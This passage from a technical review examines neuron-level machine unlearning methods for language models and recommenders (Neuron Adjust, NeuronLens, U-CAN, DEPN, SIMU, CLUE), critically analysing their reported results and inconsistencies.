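A value one standard deviation above the forget mean becomes a value one standard deviation below the retain mean. Li and colleagues flip the direction as an extra penalty. The probability of this change is p_f / (p_f + p_r), where p_f and p_r are the value's likelihoods under the forget and retain distributions. Suppose the forget mean is 2, the retain mean is 0 and both standard deviations are 1. A value of 3 then has a 98% probability of becoming −1, and a value of 0.5 stays unchanged.

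The procedure helps little with a neuron like B in the worked example. If its values average 2.00 on the forget set and 1.80 on the retain set, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, the dividing line is 1.90. About 58% of forget values lie above it, but so do 42% of retain values. A value of 2.00 has a 52% chance of changing, and it would only fall to 1.80. The edit therefore affects the retained text almost as often as the target text, and barely lowers the neuron's activation on either.

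Li and colleagues tested their methods on Gemma-2b, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b and Llama-3-70b. One task was to remove the ability to solve school maths problems while keeping the ability to program in Python, and the other was the reverse. Editing more neurons with Neuron Adjust led to more forgetting with little effect on MMLU, although programming ability declined slightly when maths was the skill being removed.

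Li and colleagues used selective pruning as a baseline, and it removed maths ability. When they targeted programming, the model produced nonsense even with only one neuron in 10,000 deleted. They suggest that programming and maths share neurons. But a collapse after so few deletions resembles the one Pochinkov and Schoots saw in Llama 2, so losing a few neurons with very large activations may explain it better than widespread sharing does.

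A model can lose its coding ability and keep its maths ability even though the two share neurons. *Reveal and Release* (2025) fine-tuned a model to forget programming, using code the model itself had written as the forget set and school maths problems as the retain set. The model then failed every problem in a strict programming test at the first attempt, but it kept its ability in maths. Fine-tuning can adjust many individual weights by different amounts, whereas pruning keeps or deletes each neuron whole. The study tested retention on the same kind of maths problems it used in training, so the result is weaker evidence that the model kept its other abilities.

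Overlapping ranges did cause Neuron Adjust to fail for some languages. Li and colleagues edited 5% of the neurons in Llama-3-8b to make it forget one of seven languages at a time. This worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but when the target was German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, performance in at least one other language also fell sharply. They suggest that the model uses a shared set of neuron values for these four languages, so no range belongs only to the target language.

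Neurons with overlapping activation ranges can still form different patterns together. Li and colleagues' second method, Key Space Detection, uses these patterns by drawing a box around the combinations of activations that the forget set produces. If a new question falls inside the box, the system stops and reports that the query is not valid. With Llama-3-70b, this reduced the maths score from 47.5% to 8.1% and the programming score from 61.1% to 0.5%, while MMLU went from 64.9% to 64.8%. These results are better than any from pruning, but the method only detects and blocks the skill. Neither Key Space Detection nor Neuron Adjust changes the weights, so anyone who has the model can switch off either method, as with a LoRA adapter.

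### Silencing one range: NeuronLens

NeuronLens, the range edit by Haider and colleagues mentioned with the worked example, is simpler than Neuron Adjust. It takes the neurons (again, components of a layer's output vector) that are most active on the target category and computes the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation on that category. It then silences each neuron when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean, a range that covers about 99% of a normal distribution.

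Unlike Neuron Adjust, this rule does not check whether a value is more typical of some other category. If another category has the same spread and a mean one standard deviation away, about 93% of its values fall inside the range, so the edit is almost the same as silencing the neuron completely. The share drops to 31% at three standard deviations and below 1% at five. Narrowing the range spares more of the other category but misses more of the target. In a test on GPT-2, widening the range kept reducing accuracy on the target up to about 2.4 standard deviations, but beyond 2.7 it mainly harmed the other categories.

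Haider and colleagues tested the method on models that sort texts into categories: 14 types of encyclopaedia article (DBPedia-14), four news topics (AG-News) and a set of emotions. They edited a layer near the end of the network, where the ranges for different categories overlap less than in early layers. They edited half of that layer's neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. They also measured how much the ranges overlapped for every pair of categories. The table shows the share of comparisons with an overlap below 25%, followed by the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

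| Model and dataset | Overlap below 25% | Target loss, range edit | Other categories' loss, whole neuron | Other categories' loss, range edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 67% | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 23% | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 22% | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 27% | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama, AG-News | 18% | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
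| Llama, Emotions | 4% | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |

Silencing whole neurons reduced accuracy on the target by about as much as the range edit in every row, but the two methods differed in how much they damaged other categories. The range edit avoided about 90% of the damage caused by silencing for GPT-2 on encyclopaedia articles, where the ranges overlap least, but only 15% for Llama on emotions, where they overlap most. In the Llama case, the model lost 59 points on categories it should have kept.

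Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because the two models behaved differently at similar levels of overlap. On emotions, where 22% of comparisons fell below the 25% mark, GPT-2 avoided more than half of the damage. On encyclopaedia articles, where 27% did, Llama avoided about a quarter. Haider and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 for each sorting task, whereas Llama worked from a few examples in the prompt. They suspect that models without task-specific training are more vulnerable to such edits.

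Llama's general ability fell less than its sorting accuracy. On the encyclopaedia task, silencing whole neurons raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.0 to 12.2, while the range edit raised it only to 7.9. Silencing neurons also lowered the MMLU score from 53% to 50.7%, while the range edit left it at about 53%. Checking only perplexity and MMLU would have missed the 66-point loss on the neighbouring categories.

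## Removing user histories from a recommender by scaling down neurons with high activation gaps

Pruning deletes a neuron's weights, while Neuron Adjust and NeuronLens leave the weights alone and change activations as the model runs. U-CAN permanently scales weights down to a fraction of their original values. It scores neurons by the half-weighted difference from the worked example. Wu and colleagues designed it for language-model recommender systems, which learn from records of what people watched or bought. If a user withdraws part of their record, the system should lose what it learned from that part and still recommend well to everyone.

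### The recommender and the "Polysemy Dilemma"

The experiments use the recommender from *LlamaRec* (Yue, Rabhi and colleagues, 2023). A small conventional model, the retriever, picks 20 candidate items. Llama 2 7B then receives a prompt with the titles of up to 20 items from the user's history, followed by the candidates, each labeled with a letter. It ranks the candidates by the probability it gives each letter as the next token. For this task, Yue and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, which has less than 1% as many parameters as the full model.

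U-CAN edits only the adapter. The private records entered the model through the adapter, so switching it off would remove their influence, whereas in the cases described earlier it would restore the influence of the unlearned data. But switching it off would also remove everything the adapter had learned about recommending, so U-CAN has to find which part to remove. U-CAN leaves the retriever unchanged, although it also learned from users' histories.

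Wu and colleagues call the problem of shared neurons the "Polysemy Dilemma." They argue that the neurons that respond most to private interactions also determine the quality of ordinary recommendations, because the model superimposes private details on general patterns. Gradient ascent therefore also changes the general patterns, and pruning removes them along with the private details. Despite the name, the argument applies to any shared neuron, polysemantic or not. Wu and colleagues assume the overlap and do not measure how many neurons it affects.

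### From activations to a risk score

A neuron in U-CAN is one input dimension of a weight matrix. Yue and colleagues attached their adapters to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Wu and colleagues don't name the matrices they edited, but if they used the same ones, their neurons are components of the vector that enters an attention layer, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer.

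The method first averages each neuron's activation over the tokens of the user's history, skipping the fixed instructions in the prompt, and then over all examples. This gives v_f for the forget set and v_r for the retain set. The activation gap is

gap = ReLU(v_f − γ × v_r), with γ = 0.5.

U-CAN rescales the gaps within each layer so the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With a retain weight of only 0.5, a shared neuron can still rank first, as neuron B did in the worked example. The formula also uses signed averages, which can mislead in the ways described earlier.

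A second score estimates how useful the neuron is for the data to be kept:

utility = (average size of the neuron's weights) × √(sum of its squared activations on the retain set).

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this score in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* to compress models. They reasoned that a small weight can matter more than a large one if its input is much stronger. When they used the score to choose half of the weights in Llama 2 7B to delete, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.7% to 56.2%, compared with 51.1% when they chose by weight size alone. They scored individual weights and compared only those feeding the same output, a restriction they found important for language models. U-CAN instead averages over all of a neuron's outputs and compares whole neurons.

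U-CAN rescales the utility scores to the range from 0 to 1 and subtracts them from the gaps:

risk = ReLU(λ × gap − (1 − λ) × utility), with λ = 0.3.

It then rescales the result again so that the highest risk is 1, and selects every neuron with a risk above 0.2. The risk is positive only if the gap is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times the utility. Since no gap is larger than 1, a neuron with a utility above 0.43 is never edited, however strongly it responds to private data.

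The five neurons from the worked example show the effect if we assume that their weights are equally large on average and that their average retain activations can replace the square root in the utility formula.

| Neuron | Gap | Utility | 0.3 × gap − 0.7 × utility | Risk | Adapter weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (private) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0% |
| B (shared) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0 | 100% |
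| C (general) | 0 | 0.83 | −0.58 | 0 | 100% |
| D (quiet) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 100% |
| E (format) | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.8% |

The utility score corrects the worst effect of the low retain weight by leaving neuron B unedited, even though B has the largest gap. Any private content in B therefore stays intact. The format neuron E still loses almost all of its adapter weight.

### A soft edit that is close to pruning

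The last column of the table comes from the formula for the share of weight that a selected neuron keeps:

share kept = 0.1 × (1 − (risk − 0.2) / 0.8)².

To scale down a neuron, U-CAN multiplies its column in the first of the adapter's two matrices by the fraction of its activation to keep. The adapter then receives only that fraction, while the original matrix still receives the full activation.

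Wu and colleagues call this "adaptive soft attenuation" and contrast it with pruning, which they say severs the pathways a model needs for general reasoning. But with their settings, the difference from pruning is small. A neuron with a risk of 0.19 keeps 100% of its adapter weight, while one with a risk of 0.21 keeps 9.8%. The share falls to 5.6% at a risk of 0.4, 2.5% at 0.6, and 0.6% at 0.8. Every selected neuron loses at least 90% of its weight, so the reduction is gradual only over the remaining 10%. Replacing the factor of 0.1 with 1 would remove the jump at the threshold.

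An older method has a similar jump. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) argue that pruning treats a weight barely over the threshold like one that matters far more to the forget set. Their method therefore reduces a selected weight more when its importance ratio is higher (importance to the forget set divided by importance to all training data, as in Muizz and colleagues' test of thresholds). In most of their experiments, the threshold was a ratio of 10 and the share kept was 1 divided by the ratio, so a weight with a ratio of 9.9 is unchanged, while one with a ratio of 10.1 keeps 9.9% of its value. For recognising faces, where the classes are more alike, they chose settings under which no selected weight keeps more than 0.2%.

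### Results on films and groceries

Wu and colleagues tested U-CAN on ML-100K, a set of about 100,000 film ratings, and on Pantry, a set of Amazon reviews of groceries and household supplies. They describe the typical request as one user withdrawing a few interactions, but their forget set was a random 25% of all interactions. The main measure was Recall@10, the share of cases in which the right item is among the top ten recommendations.

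They compared U-CAN with gradient ascent, NPO, retraining and LLM-Eraser, a 2025 method by Shengming Zhang and colleagues. LLM-Eraser scores neurons for their importance to the unwanted knowledge and prunes selectively. It then trains the model further with contrastive distillation, which is meant to separate unwanted knowledge from the rest. They did not include E2URec, an earlier method designed for recommenders. *Towards Efficient and Effective Unlearning of Large Language Models for Recommendation* (2024) describes how E2URec updates only a LoRA adapter, guided by two teacher models.

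| Model | ML-100K, forget | ML-100K, retain | Pantry, forget | Pantry, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2381 | 0.1180 | 0.0416 | 0.0464 |
| Retrained | 0.1999 | 0.1131 | 0.0380 | 0.0318 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2303 | 0.1030 | 0.0416 | 0.0416 |
| NPO | 0.2248 | 0.1030 | 0.0416 | 0.0416 |
| LLM-Eraser | 0.1714 | 0.1032 | 0.0347 | 0.0406 |
| U-CAN | 0.1435 | 0.1098 | 0.0356 | 0.0469 |

On ML-100K, U-CAN lowered recall on the forget set the most and preserved recall on the retain set better than the other unlearning methods. But the retrained model, which was trained without the forgotten records, still ranks the right film in the top ten in 20% of cases, because it can infer a user's taste from the history in the prompt. Retraining lowered forget-set recall by 0.038 and U-CAN lowered it by 0.095, so about 60% of U-CAN's reduction went beyond what unlearning required. The unedited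 model's forget-set recall is closer to the retrained model's (0.038 away) than U-CAN's is (0.056 away).

Wu and colleagues' summary score increases with this overshoot. It averages recall with two measures of ranking quality, then subtracts the percentage fall on the retain set from the percentage fall on the forget set. On ML-100K, the retrained model scores 13.9 and U-CAN scores 29.5.

Recall also understates the damage on the retain set. It fell by 7%, but mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the right item is nearer the top, fell by 26%, from 0.0456 to 0.0337. The right film usually stayed in the top ten but moved down the list. The published figures here contain at least one error, because U-CAN's mean reciprocal rank is higher for the top five than for the top ten, and a longer list cannot lower the score.

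The Pantry results are harder to interpret. U-CAN came closer to the retrained model on the forget set than any other method, and retain-set recall rose slightly. However, the retrained model is a poor standard here because it lost almost a third of its recall on the retain set, the data it was trained on, compared with 4% on ML-100K.

The two gradient methods are also oddly weak baselines. Gradient ascent reduced the forget score to zero in the news experiment described earlier, but here it changed only 0.1% of the model's top predictions on the ML-100K forget set. Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to the network's shared structure, but overly gentle settings would explain it just as well.

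### Removing one component at a time

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, removing one of U-CAN's main components each time. One version scored neurons by their forget-set activations alone, another had no utility score, and a third set the selected weights to zero instead of scaling them down. The table gives the results for ML-100K. The last column shows how often the model's top prediction on the forget set changed.

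| Version | Recall, forget | Recall, retain | Top predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full U-CAN | 0.1435 | 0.1098 | 6.5% |
| No comparison with retain set | 0.1502 | 0.0770 | 1.9% |
| No utility score | 0.2070 | 0.1197 | 4.1% |
| Zeroing instead of scaling | 0.1536 | 0.0820 | 5.0% |

Yue and colleagues' version of ML-100K has 610 users, with one test item each. The retain figures match whole numbers of hits out of 610, so the original model probably found 72 of the test items and full U-CAN found 67. U-CAN probably found 47 without the comparison, 73 without the utility score, and 50 with zeroing.

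The study's best evidence for using activation gaps comes from the version of U-CAN that doesn't compare activations between the two datasets. It forgot roughly as much as full U-CAN but lost 25 hits on the retain set instead of 5. The comparison seems to have kept the edit away from neurons that general recommendations depend on.

It is surprising, though, that the comparison helped so much. If the forget set is a random quarter of the records, most neurons should have nearly the same average activation on both sets. The gap v_f − 0.5 × v_r is then about half of v_f for those neurons, and rescaling cancels the half, so the scores with and without the comparison should be almost identical. The large difference in results suggests that the two sets differ systematically. The recall scores also suggest this, since even the retrained model scored nearly twice as high on the forget set as on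 the retain set. Whatever the difference is, it will also affect the activation gaps, as the layout of contact records did for neuron E.

Without the utility score, the model forgot much less than it did with the score, and it had slightly more hits than the original model. The score is meant to protect useful neurons, so removing it should have made the model forget more and recommend worse.

One possible reason is the repeated rescaling. Sun and colleagues note that large language models have a few dimensions with values about 100 times the typical size. Suppose one such neuron has a raw gap of 50 and a raw utility of 100, and a private neuron has a gap of 2 and a utility of 1. After rescaling, the private neuron's scores are 0.04 and 0.01. Without the utility score, its risk is 0.04, so the edit changes only the very large neuron. With the utility score, the large neuron is excluded because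 its utility is so high. The private neuron's value is 0.3 × 0.04 − 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.005. If that is the highest value left, the final rescaling turns it into 1, and the neuron loses all its adapter weight.

In that case, the utility score would strengthen forgetting by spreading the edit to many more neurons, not by protecting the useful ones. Wu and colleagues do not report how many neurons each version edited, which would show whether this happened. Their test of different values of λ fits this explanation better than their suggestion that a stronger utility score filters out neurons selected by mistake. As λ fell from 0.9 to 0.3, giving utility more influence, forget-set recall dropped from 0.2270 to 0.1435. Filtering out mistaken selections should also reduce damage to the retain set, but retain-set recall fell too, from 0.1180 to 0.1098. The best value was the lowest one they tried, so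 an even lower one might have produced more forgetting.

The comparison with zeroing is just as puzzling. If both versions selected the same neurons, they differ by at most 10% of the selected weights, yet zeroing produced 17 fewer hits on the retain set than scaling did. On Pantry, scaling raised perplexity on the forget set to 69.7, but zeroing raised it only to 23.7, even though it is the more severe edit. Either the versions differed in some other way, or small changes to the weights have large and erratic effects.

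Small differences between versions could also be chance. U-CAN's edit involves no randomness once the model is trained, so repeating it on the same model gives the same result, but a model trained from a different random starting point could give a different one. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained the same image classifier 75 times from different random starting points and applied several unlearning methods to each copy. With a corrected, fully deterministic version of Foster and colleagues' method, accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points across copies (calculated from the average variance). A related method hardly varied, so nobody can tell in advance how stable a new one will be. Wu and colleagues report no measure of variation. The loss of 20 hits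 without the comparison is large enough to take seriously, but the 6-hit difference between full U-CAN and the version without a utility score may be chance.

### Does a higher threshold forget more?

Wu and colleagues also varied the risk threshold and report that raising it consistently strengthened forgetting on both datasets. According to their formulas, raising it should weaken forgetting. U-CAN edits the neurons whose risk is above the threshold, so a higher threshold selects fewer of them. It also weakens the edit to those still selected. A neuron with a risk of 0.6 keeps 2.5% of its adapter weight at a threshold of 0.2 and 4.4% at 0.4.

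Their explanation is also inconsistent. They attribute the result first to "stricter selection" and then to "broader neuron coverage", although a stricter rule covers fewer neurons. The experiment may have used a different quantity from the one in the formula, such as the share of neurons to edit. Alternatively, editing fewer neurons could happen to change the outputs more. Until this is resolved, users can't know whether to raise or lower the method's main parameter.

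### Changed outputs and precise edits

Wu and colleagues use three more measures on the forget set to show that U-CAN erases content instead of hiding it. These are how often the top prediction changes, the perplexity, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's probabilities are from the original's. U-CAN produced the largest changes on all three. On Pantry, it changed 25% of top predictions, compared with 19% for LLM-Eraser and 1% or less for the gradient methods.

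All three measures rise as the edited model moves further from the original, even if it gets no closer to the retrained model. Random damage to the recommender would also raise them. Wu and colleagues interpret high perplexity as a sign that specific memories have been lost, but they don't report perplexity for the retrained model or the retain set, so readers can't tell lost memories from general damage.

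Correctly forgetting randomly chosen data can lower a model's accuracy on that data only slightly. Foster and colleagues made an image classifier forget 100 random images. The original network recognised 95.3% of them, and a network retrained without them recognised 94.1%. Their method scored 93.6%, close to the retrained network. Another method lowered accuracy to 59.0%, which would count as much better forgetting by Wu and colleagues' measures.

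A later study of recommenders, *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), uses a more suitable test. It compares the edited model's predictions on the forget set with the retrained model's, and counts a smaller distance as better. Retraining the study's Llama 2 recommender on a larger set of film ratings took about 37 hours, while unlearning took about 3. Wu and colleagues had already retrained their own model for the recall comparison, so they could have used that retrained model as the reference for all three measures.

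Wu and colleagues give examples of written answers to show that the model keeps its general ability after unlearning. Asked to explain the plot of *Toy Story*, the U-CAN model names the studio, the director and the release date but doesn't describe the plot. They mark this answer as a success and the gradient ascent model's answer as a failure, although the gradient ascent model does describe how the story begins. In another example, they fault both rival models for writing four sentences when the prompt asked for five, but count U-CAN's answer as a success even though it also has four.

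The theory appendix shows only what follows directly from the formulas, for example that a higher risk never leads to a weaker reduction. It gives no limit on how much private content can remain or how far the edited model can be from a retrained one. According to the limitations appendix, U-CAN offers no formal privacy guarantee, and nobody has tested it against attackers who adapt to it. That appendix also refers to tests that try to extract or infer the forgotten data, but the paper contains no results from any.

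The study also lacks a control like the one in Michaud and colleagues' Python experiments. Here, the control would be to scale down the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Without one, the ablations show that one way of choosing neurons did less damage than another, but not that the chosen neurons held the users' records. U-CAN also leaves every highly useful neuron untouched, so the records might survive in those neurons even when forget-set recall is low.

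## Sorting neurons into private, general and shared

Other researchers sort the neurons first, rather than relying on a utility discount as U-CAN does. They look for neurons that matter only to the forget set, only to the retain set, or to both, and treat the shared ones separately. Most of these methods also measure how much a neuron affects the output instead of using the activation gap.

### Gradient attribution and "privacy neurons"

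In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for "privacy neurons" in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained it on emails from the company Enron, then scored the hidden units of its feed-forward layers by how much each contributed to recalling 20 memorised phone numbers.

Their score is a form of gradient attribution. The gradient at a neuron's actual activation can mislead. Suppose the probability of the right digit rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.9. If the actual activation is 2, the gradient there is zero, yet silencing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.8. DEPN therefore raises the activation from zero to its actual value β in m = 20 equal steps, measures the gradient at each step, and computes

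attribution = β × (average gradient over the steps).

In the example, the gradient is 0.8 for half of the steps and zero for the rest. The average is 0.4, and multiplying by β = 2 gives 0.8, the effect of silencing the neuron. But the score measures each neuron's effect with all the others intact. If either of two neurons is enough for the model to recall the number, silencing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

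DEPN sets the activations of the top-scoring neurons to zero. Silencing 200 of BERT's 36,864 hidden units reduced the average exposure of the phone numbers from 15.7 to 9.8, while perplexity rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. Exposure is logarithmic, so each point lost puts a phone number twice as far down an attacker's list of guesses. However, silencing 200 random neurons achieved more than half of that reduction. The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. Exposure fell by 2.8 points when the prompt was "Contact me at", the phrase in the training emails, but by only 0.5 when it was "My phone number is". DEPN may have found neurons tied to a phrase, like neuron E in the worked example, which was tied to a layout.

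Later tests of DEPN found different side effects, even on the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that DEPN raised average perplexity from 16.2 to 17.6. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) found that it multiplied perplexity by 46 to 144, although it removed no more than 0.02% of the neurons. So much damage from so few deletions again suggests that DEPN removed a few neurons with very large activations. Small differences in implementation could determine whether those neurons rank near the top.

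### Adding a comparison to the score

DEPN scores neurons on private text alone, so it can't tell a private neuron from a shared one. Shaaban and Elmahallawy compute two attributions for each neuron, c on a private record and c′ on the same record with placeholders such as "[FIRSTNAME]" instead of the private values. They measure a neuron's effect on the model's internal representation of the record, specifically on its distance from the representation in a second model that never saw the private values. The neuron's score is

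(c − c′) / (|c| + |c′| + ε),

where ε is the median of |c| + |c′| across all neurons. This combines features of the difference and the ratio. If we use the activations from the worked example in place of attributions, A scores 0.35, E 0.30, B 0.04 and D 0.03, so neither the loud shared neuron nor the quiet one ranks highly. The placeholder text also has the same layout as the private record, which should bring E's score close to zero.

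Before pruning, an attacker trying to pick a hidden name from 50 candidates succeeded 40.9% of the time on Gemma-2-2B. Pruning the top 0.8% of neurons lowered this to 9.3%, while pruning equally many random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 31.2%. Pruning the top neurons did not raise perplexity on new text. But in Llama-3.2-1B, trained on Yelp reviews, pruning the same share of neurons multiplied perplexity by 55, so a well-matched comparison does not always prevent pruning from severely damaging the model.

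Another approach uses training to select the neurons. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in GPT-Neo a switch and trained the switches while leaving the weights fixed. The training objective lowers the probability of private details, preserves the prediction of the text as a whole, and penalises each neuron switched off. Because the switches are trained together, the method can in principle find two neurons that compensate for each other when either is switched off, which DEPN would miss.

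Erasing nearly all the private details required switching off about 3.5% of the neurons, but accuracy on general text began to fall at 2%. They attribute this fall to entanglement. They also found nearly the same neurons for two separate sets of dates, and rather different ones for other categories of detail. They call this specificity, but it could equally mean that the switches selected neurons for producing dates in general, which the model also needs for public dates.

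### SIMU: including or excluding shared neurons

Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, use attribution to decide which neurons to train further, instead of silencing them. A neuron here is one component of a feed-forward layer's output vector. For each example in the forget set, they scale the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value β in m steps, usually five, and measure the loss L = −log P, where P is the probability of the correct next token. The score is

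attribution = sum over examples of β × (average gradient of L over the steps).

A neuron is "critical" if its score exceeds a fraction t of the highest score in its layer.

This formula appears to have the wrong sign as published. A neuron that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.11, so its score is about −2.2. Selecting the neurons with the highest scores would then favour those that hinder recall of the forget set. DEPN avoids this by taking the gradient of the probability. The SIMU code may reverse the sign or use absolute values, but the paper describes neither step.

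The threshold is also set relative to one neuron in each layer, so the number of neurons selected can vary widely. On the TOFU benchmark, SIMU marked 722 of 131,072 neurons in Llama 2 7B as critical (0.6%, with t = 0.3). In the smaller OLMo-1B, it marked 29,554 of 32,768 (90%, with t = 0.1), so the mask hardly localised anything.

SIMU then applies gradient difference with an optimiser that takes the curvature of the loss into account. It updates the critical neurons' weights and all the attention layers, and freezes everything else. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with the same training without a mask on LUME, a benchmark that combines invented stories, fake personal details and real documents. Both methods removed nearly everything they were meant to from Llama 2 7B. The model then answered 71% of the questions about retained material correctly after SIMU, and 62% after the unmasked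 training. They did not compare SIMU with a random mask of the same size.

They also tested whether to include shared neurons, which they call "dual neurons". Their forget-only mask contains neurons that are critical only to the forget set, while their dual mask adds those critical to both sets. In OLMo-1B on LUME, the dual mask gave slightly better results, including on the retained material. They describe the difference as "not quite significant" but suggest that excluding shared neurons may be a mistake. This may be because gradient difference also trains on the retain set, and that training can't adjust the shared neurons to repair damage if they are frozen.

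The neuron counts in this experiment are hard to reconcile. A figure gives 1,768 active forget-only neurons, 14,968 active dual neurons and 2,802 neurons active in both masks. The last group can't be a subset of the first, because it is larger. The counts could instead describe neurons only in the forget-only mask, neurons only in the dual mask, and neurons in both. But then the dual mask would lack 1,768 of the 4,570 neurons in the forget-only mask, although by definition it should include all of them. The three counts also add up to 19,538, whereas the paper's list of settings gives 23,089 critical neurons for the same model and benchmark. The figure therefore supports only the rough conclusion that shared neurons greatly outnumbered forget-only ones.

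Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much the neuron mask contributes. As they raised the threshold t from 0.1 to 1.0, selecting fewer neurons, the combined score for forgetting and retention rose almost steadily. No neuron can exceed the threshold at t = 1.0, so the mask should be empty. The best results therefore came when SIMU edited few or no feed-forward neurons, which suggests that the fully trained attention layers were responsible for most of the effect.

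### CLUE: turning circuits into logic

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an ICLR 2026 paper, addresses neurons that can take over for each other. The researchers ask which combination of edits would stop one behaviour while preserving another. Their "neurons", called "nodes (neurons)" in the conference abstract, are nodes in a graph of the model, such as a feed-forward layer or the query matrix of one attention head. Each node can contain hundreds of thousands of weights or more, so it is much larger than a hidden unit.

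CLUE first finds two circuits. A circuit is a small part of the graph that can nearly reproduce the whole model's output on a given dataset. The forget circuit does this for the forget set, and the retain circuit does it for the retain set.

CLUE then works out how the nodes in each circuit combine. In an AND gate, a node needs all of its inputs, so corrupting any one of them stops it from working. In an OR gate, one input is enough, so restoring any one input in a corrupted model makes the node work again. CLUE runs both tests on every connection. If a connection matters in both, each input adds part of the effect.

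Next, CLUE translates the gates into logical clauses. Each node has the value 1 if it should stay as it is and 0 if it should change. The forget circuit's output, F, must be 0, and the retain circuit's output, R, must be 1. A satisfiability solver then labels the nodes by searching for values that make every clause true.

Suppose that node A or node B alone can recall a phone number, and that writing ordinary sentences requires both B and C. The relevant clauses are:

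- F = A OR B gives "not A, or F" and "not B, or F". Since F must be 0, A and B must both be 0.
- R = B AND C gives "B, or not R" and "C, or not R". Since R must be 1, B and C must both be 1.

A is therefore a forget node and C is a retain node. B would have to be both 0 and 1, so it is what CLUE calls a conflict node, a node that has to change for the forget set and stay the same for the retain set.

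Now suppose that recalling the number requires both A and B. F = A AND B gives the clause "not A, or not B, or F", so only one of the two has to be 0 for F to be 0. Ordinary sentences still require B, so the solver changes A and keeps B, which lets CLUE remove the private content without editing the shared node. B is active on both datasets in both cases, and its activations could be identical, so measuring an activation gap could not distinguish the two cases.

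However, a node's label sometimes depends on which solution the solver happens to find, not just on the node itself. If the number requires nodes A and B together but ordinary sentences need only one of them, the solver can change either, and whichever it changes becomes the "forget" node.

CLUE also simplifies gates whose inputs add together. It treats them as OR gates in the forget circuit, where every input must change, and as AND gates in the retain circuit, where every input must stay the same. A node that feeds such a gate in both circuits will usually count as a conflict, even if a partial change would be enough, so CLUE may overcount conflict nodes.

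After sorting the nodes, CLUE fine-tunes the model in two stages. It first trains the forget nodes, with no retain loss, for one pass through the data so that the model refuses questions from the forget set. It then trains the conflict nodes for five passes on both the refusals and the retain set. All other nodes stay frozen.

### How precise is CLUE?

Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on Zephyr-7B, using WMDP's cyberattack questions as the forget set. They used four retain sets in turn: Winogrande (working out what a pronoun or blank refers to), SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), RTE (whether one sentence implies another) and Bool (evaluating logical expressions). General utility is the average of 12 scores on other benchmarks. The original model scored 55.5% on the WMDP questions and 62.4% on general utility. All figures in the table are percentages.

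| Retain set | Forget nodes | Conflict nodes | WMDP Cyber accuracy | Retain accuracy, before and after | General utility | General utility, best other localisation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 15.7 | 32.3 | 30.3 | 72.9, 99.2 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| SST-2 | 3.7 | 44.2 | 26.7 | 72.7, 91.0 | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| RTE | 5.0 | 43.1 | 25.6 | 70.3, 78.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 |
| Bool | 3.9 | 44.1 | 27.6 | 55.5, 50.5 | 43.4 | 39.6 |

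CLUE preserved general utility better than the four other localisation methods with every retain set, but only by 0.4 to 3.8 points. It still lost 17 to 24 points compared with the original model.

With SST-2 as the retain set, the edited model scored 23.9% on MMLU, about what random guessing would give on four-option questions. WMDP also has four options per question, so the model's 26.7% there is weak evidence that it lost cyberattack knowledge in particular. The edit was more selective with the other three retain sets, where MMLU accuracy stayed between 37% and 41%.

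CLUE also changed a large share of the model's parameters, 58% on this task and 55% and 56% on two others. The other localisation methods changed more, between 74% and 90%. They include DEPN, which originally edited about 0.5% of BERT's hidden units, so these comparisons don't show how DEPN performs as a narrow edit. But Chen and colleagues also compared the methods at equal shares of edited parameters, from 10% to 90%, and CLUE did best throughout. CLUE therefore seems to choose nodes better than the other methods do, even if its choice is not precise in absolute terms.

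The node counts also suggest that CLUE has limited precision. Forget and conflict nodes together made up about 48% of the network with every retain set, so the choice of retain set affected how CLUE labelled these nodes but hardly changed how many it edited. With Winogrande as the retain set, biological hazards gave 15.6% forget nodes and 32.3% conflict nodes, almost the same as cyberattacks. The circuits may partly reflect what the two tests have in common, such as answering multiple-choice questions, though equal counts don't prove that the nodes are the same. Denser circuits also led to more forgetting, as one would expect if the amount of editing matters as well as its location.

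### Why retain accuracy rose

Accuracy on Winogrande, the retain task, rose from 72.9% to 99.2% because the retain loss is ordinary training on that task. The second stage trains the model on Winogrande for five passes while also teaching it to refuse questions about cyberattacks, so the gain doesn't measure how well CLUE protected an existing skill.

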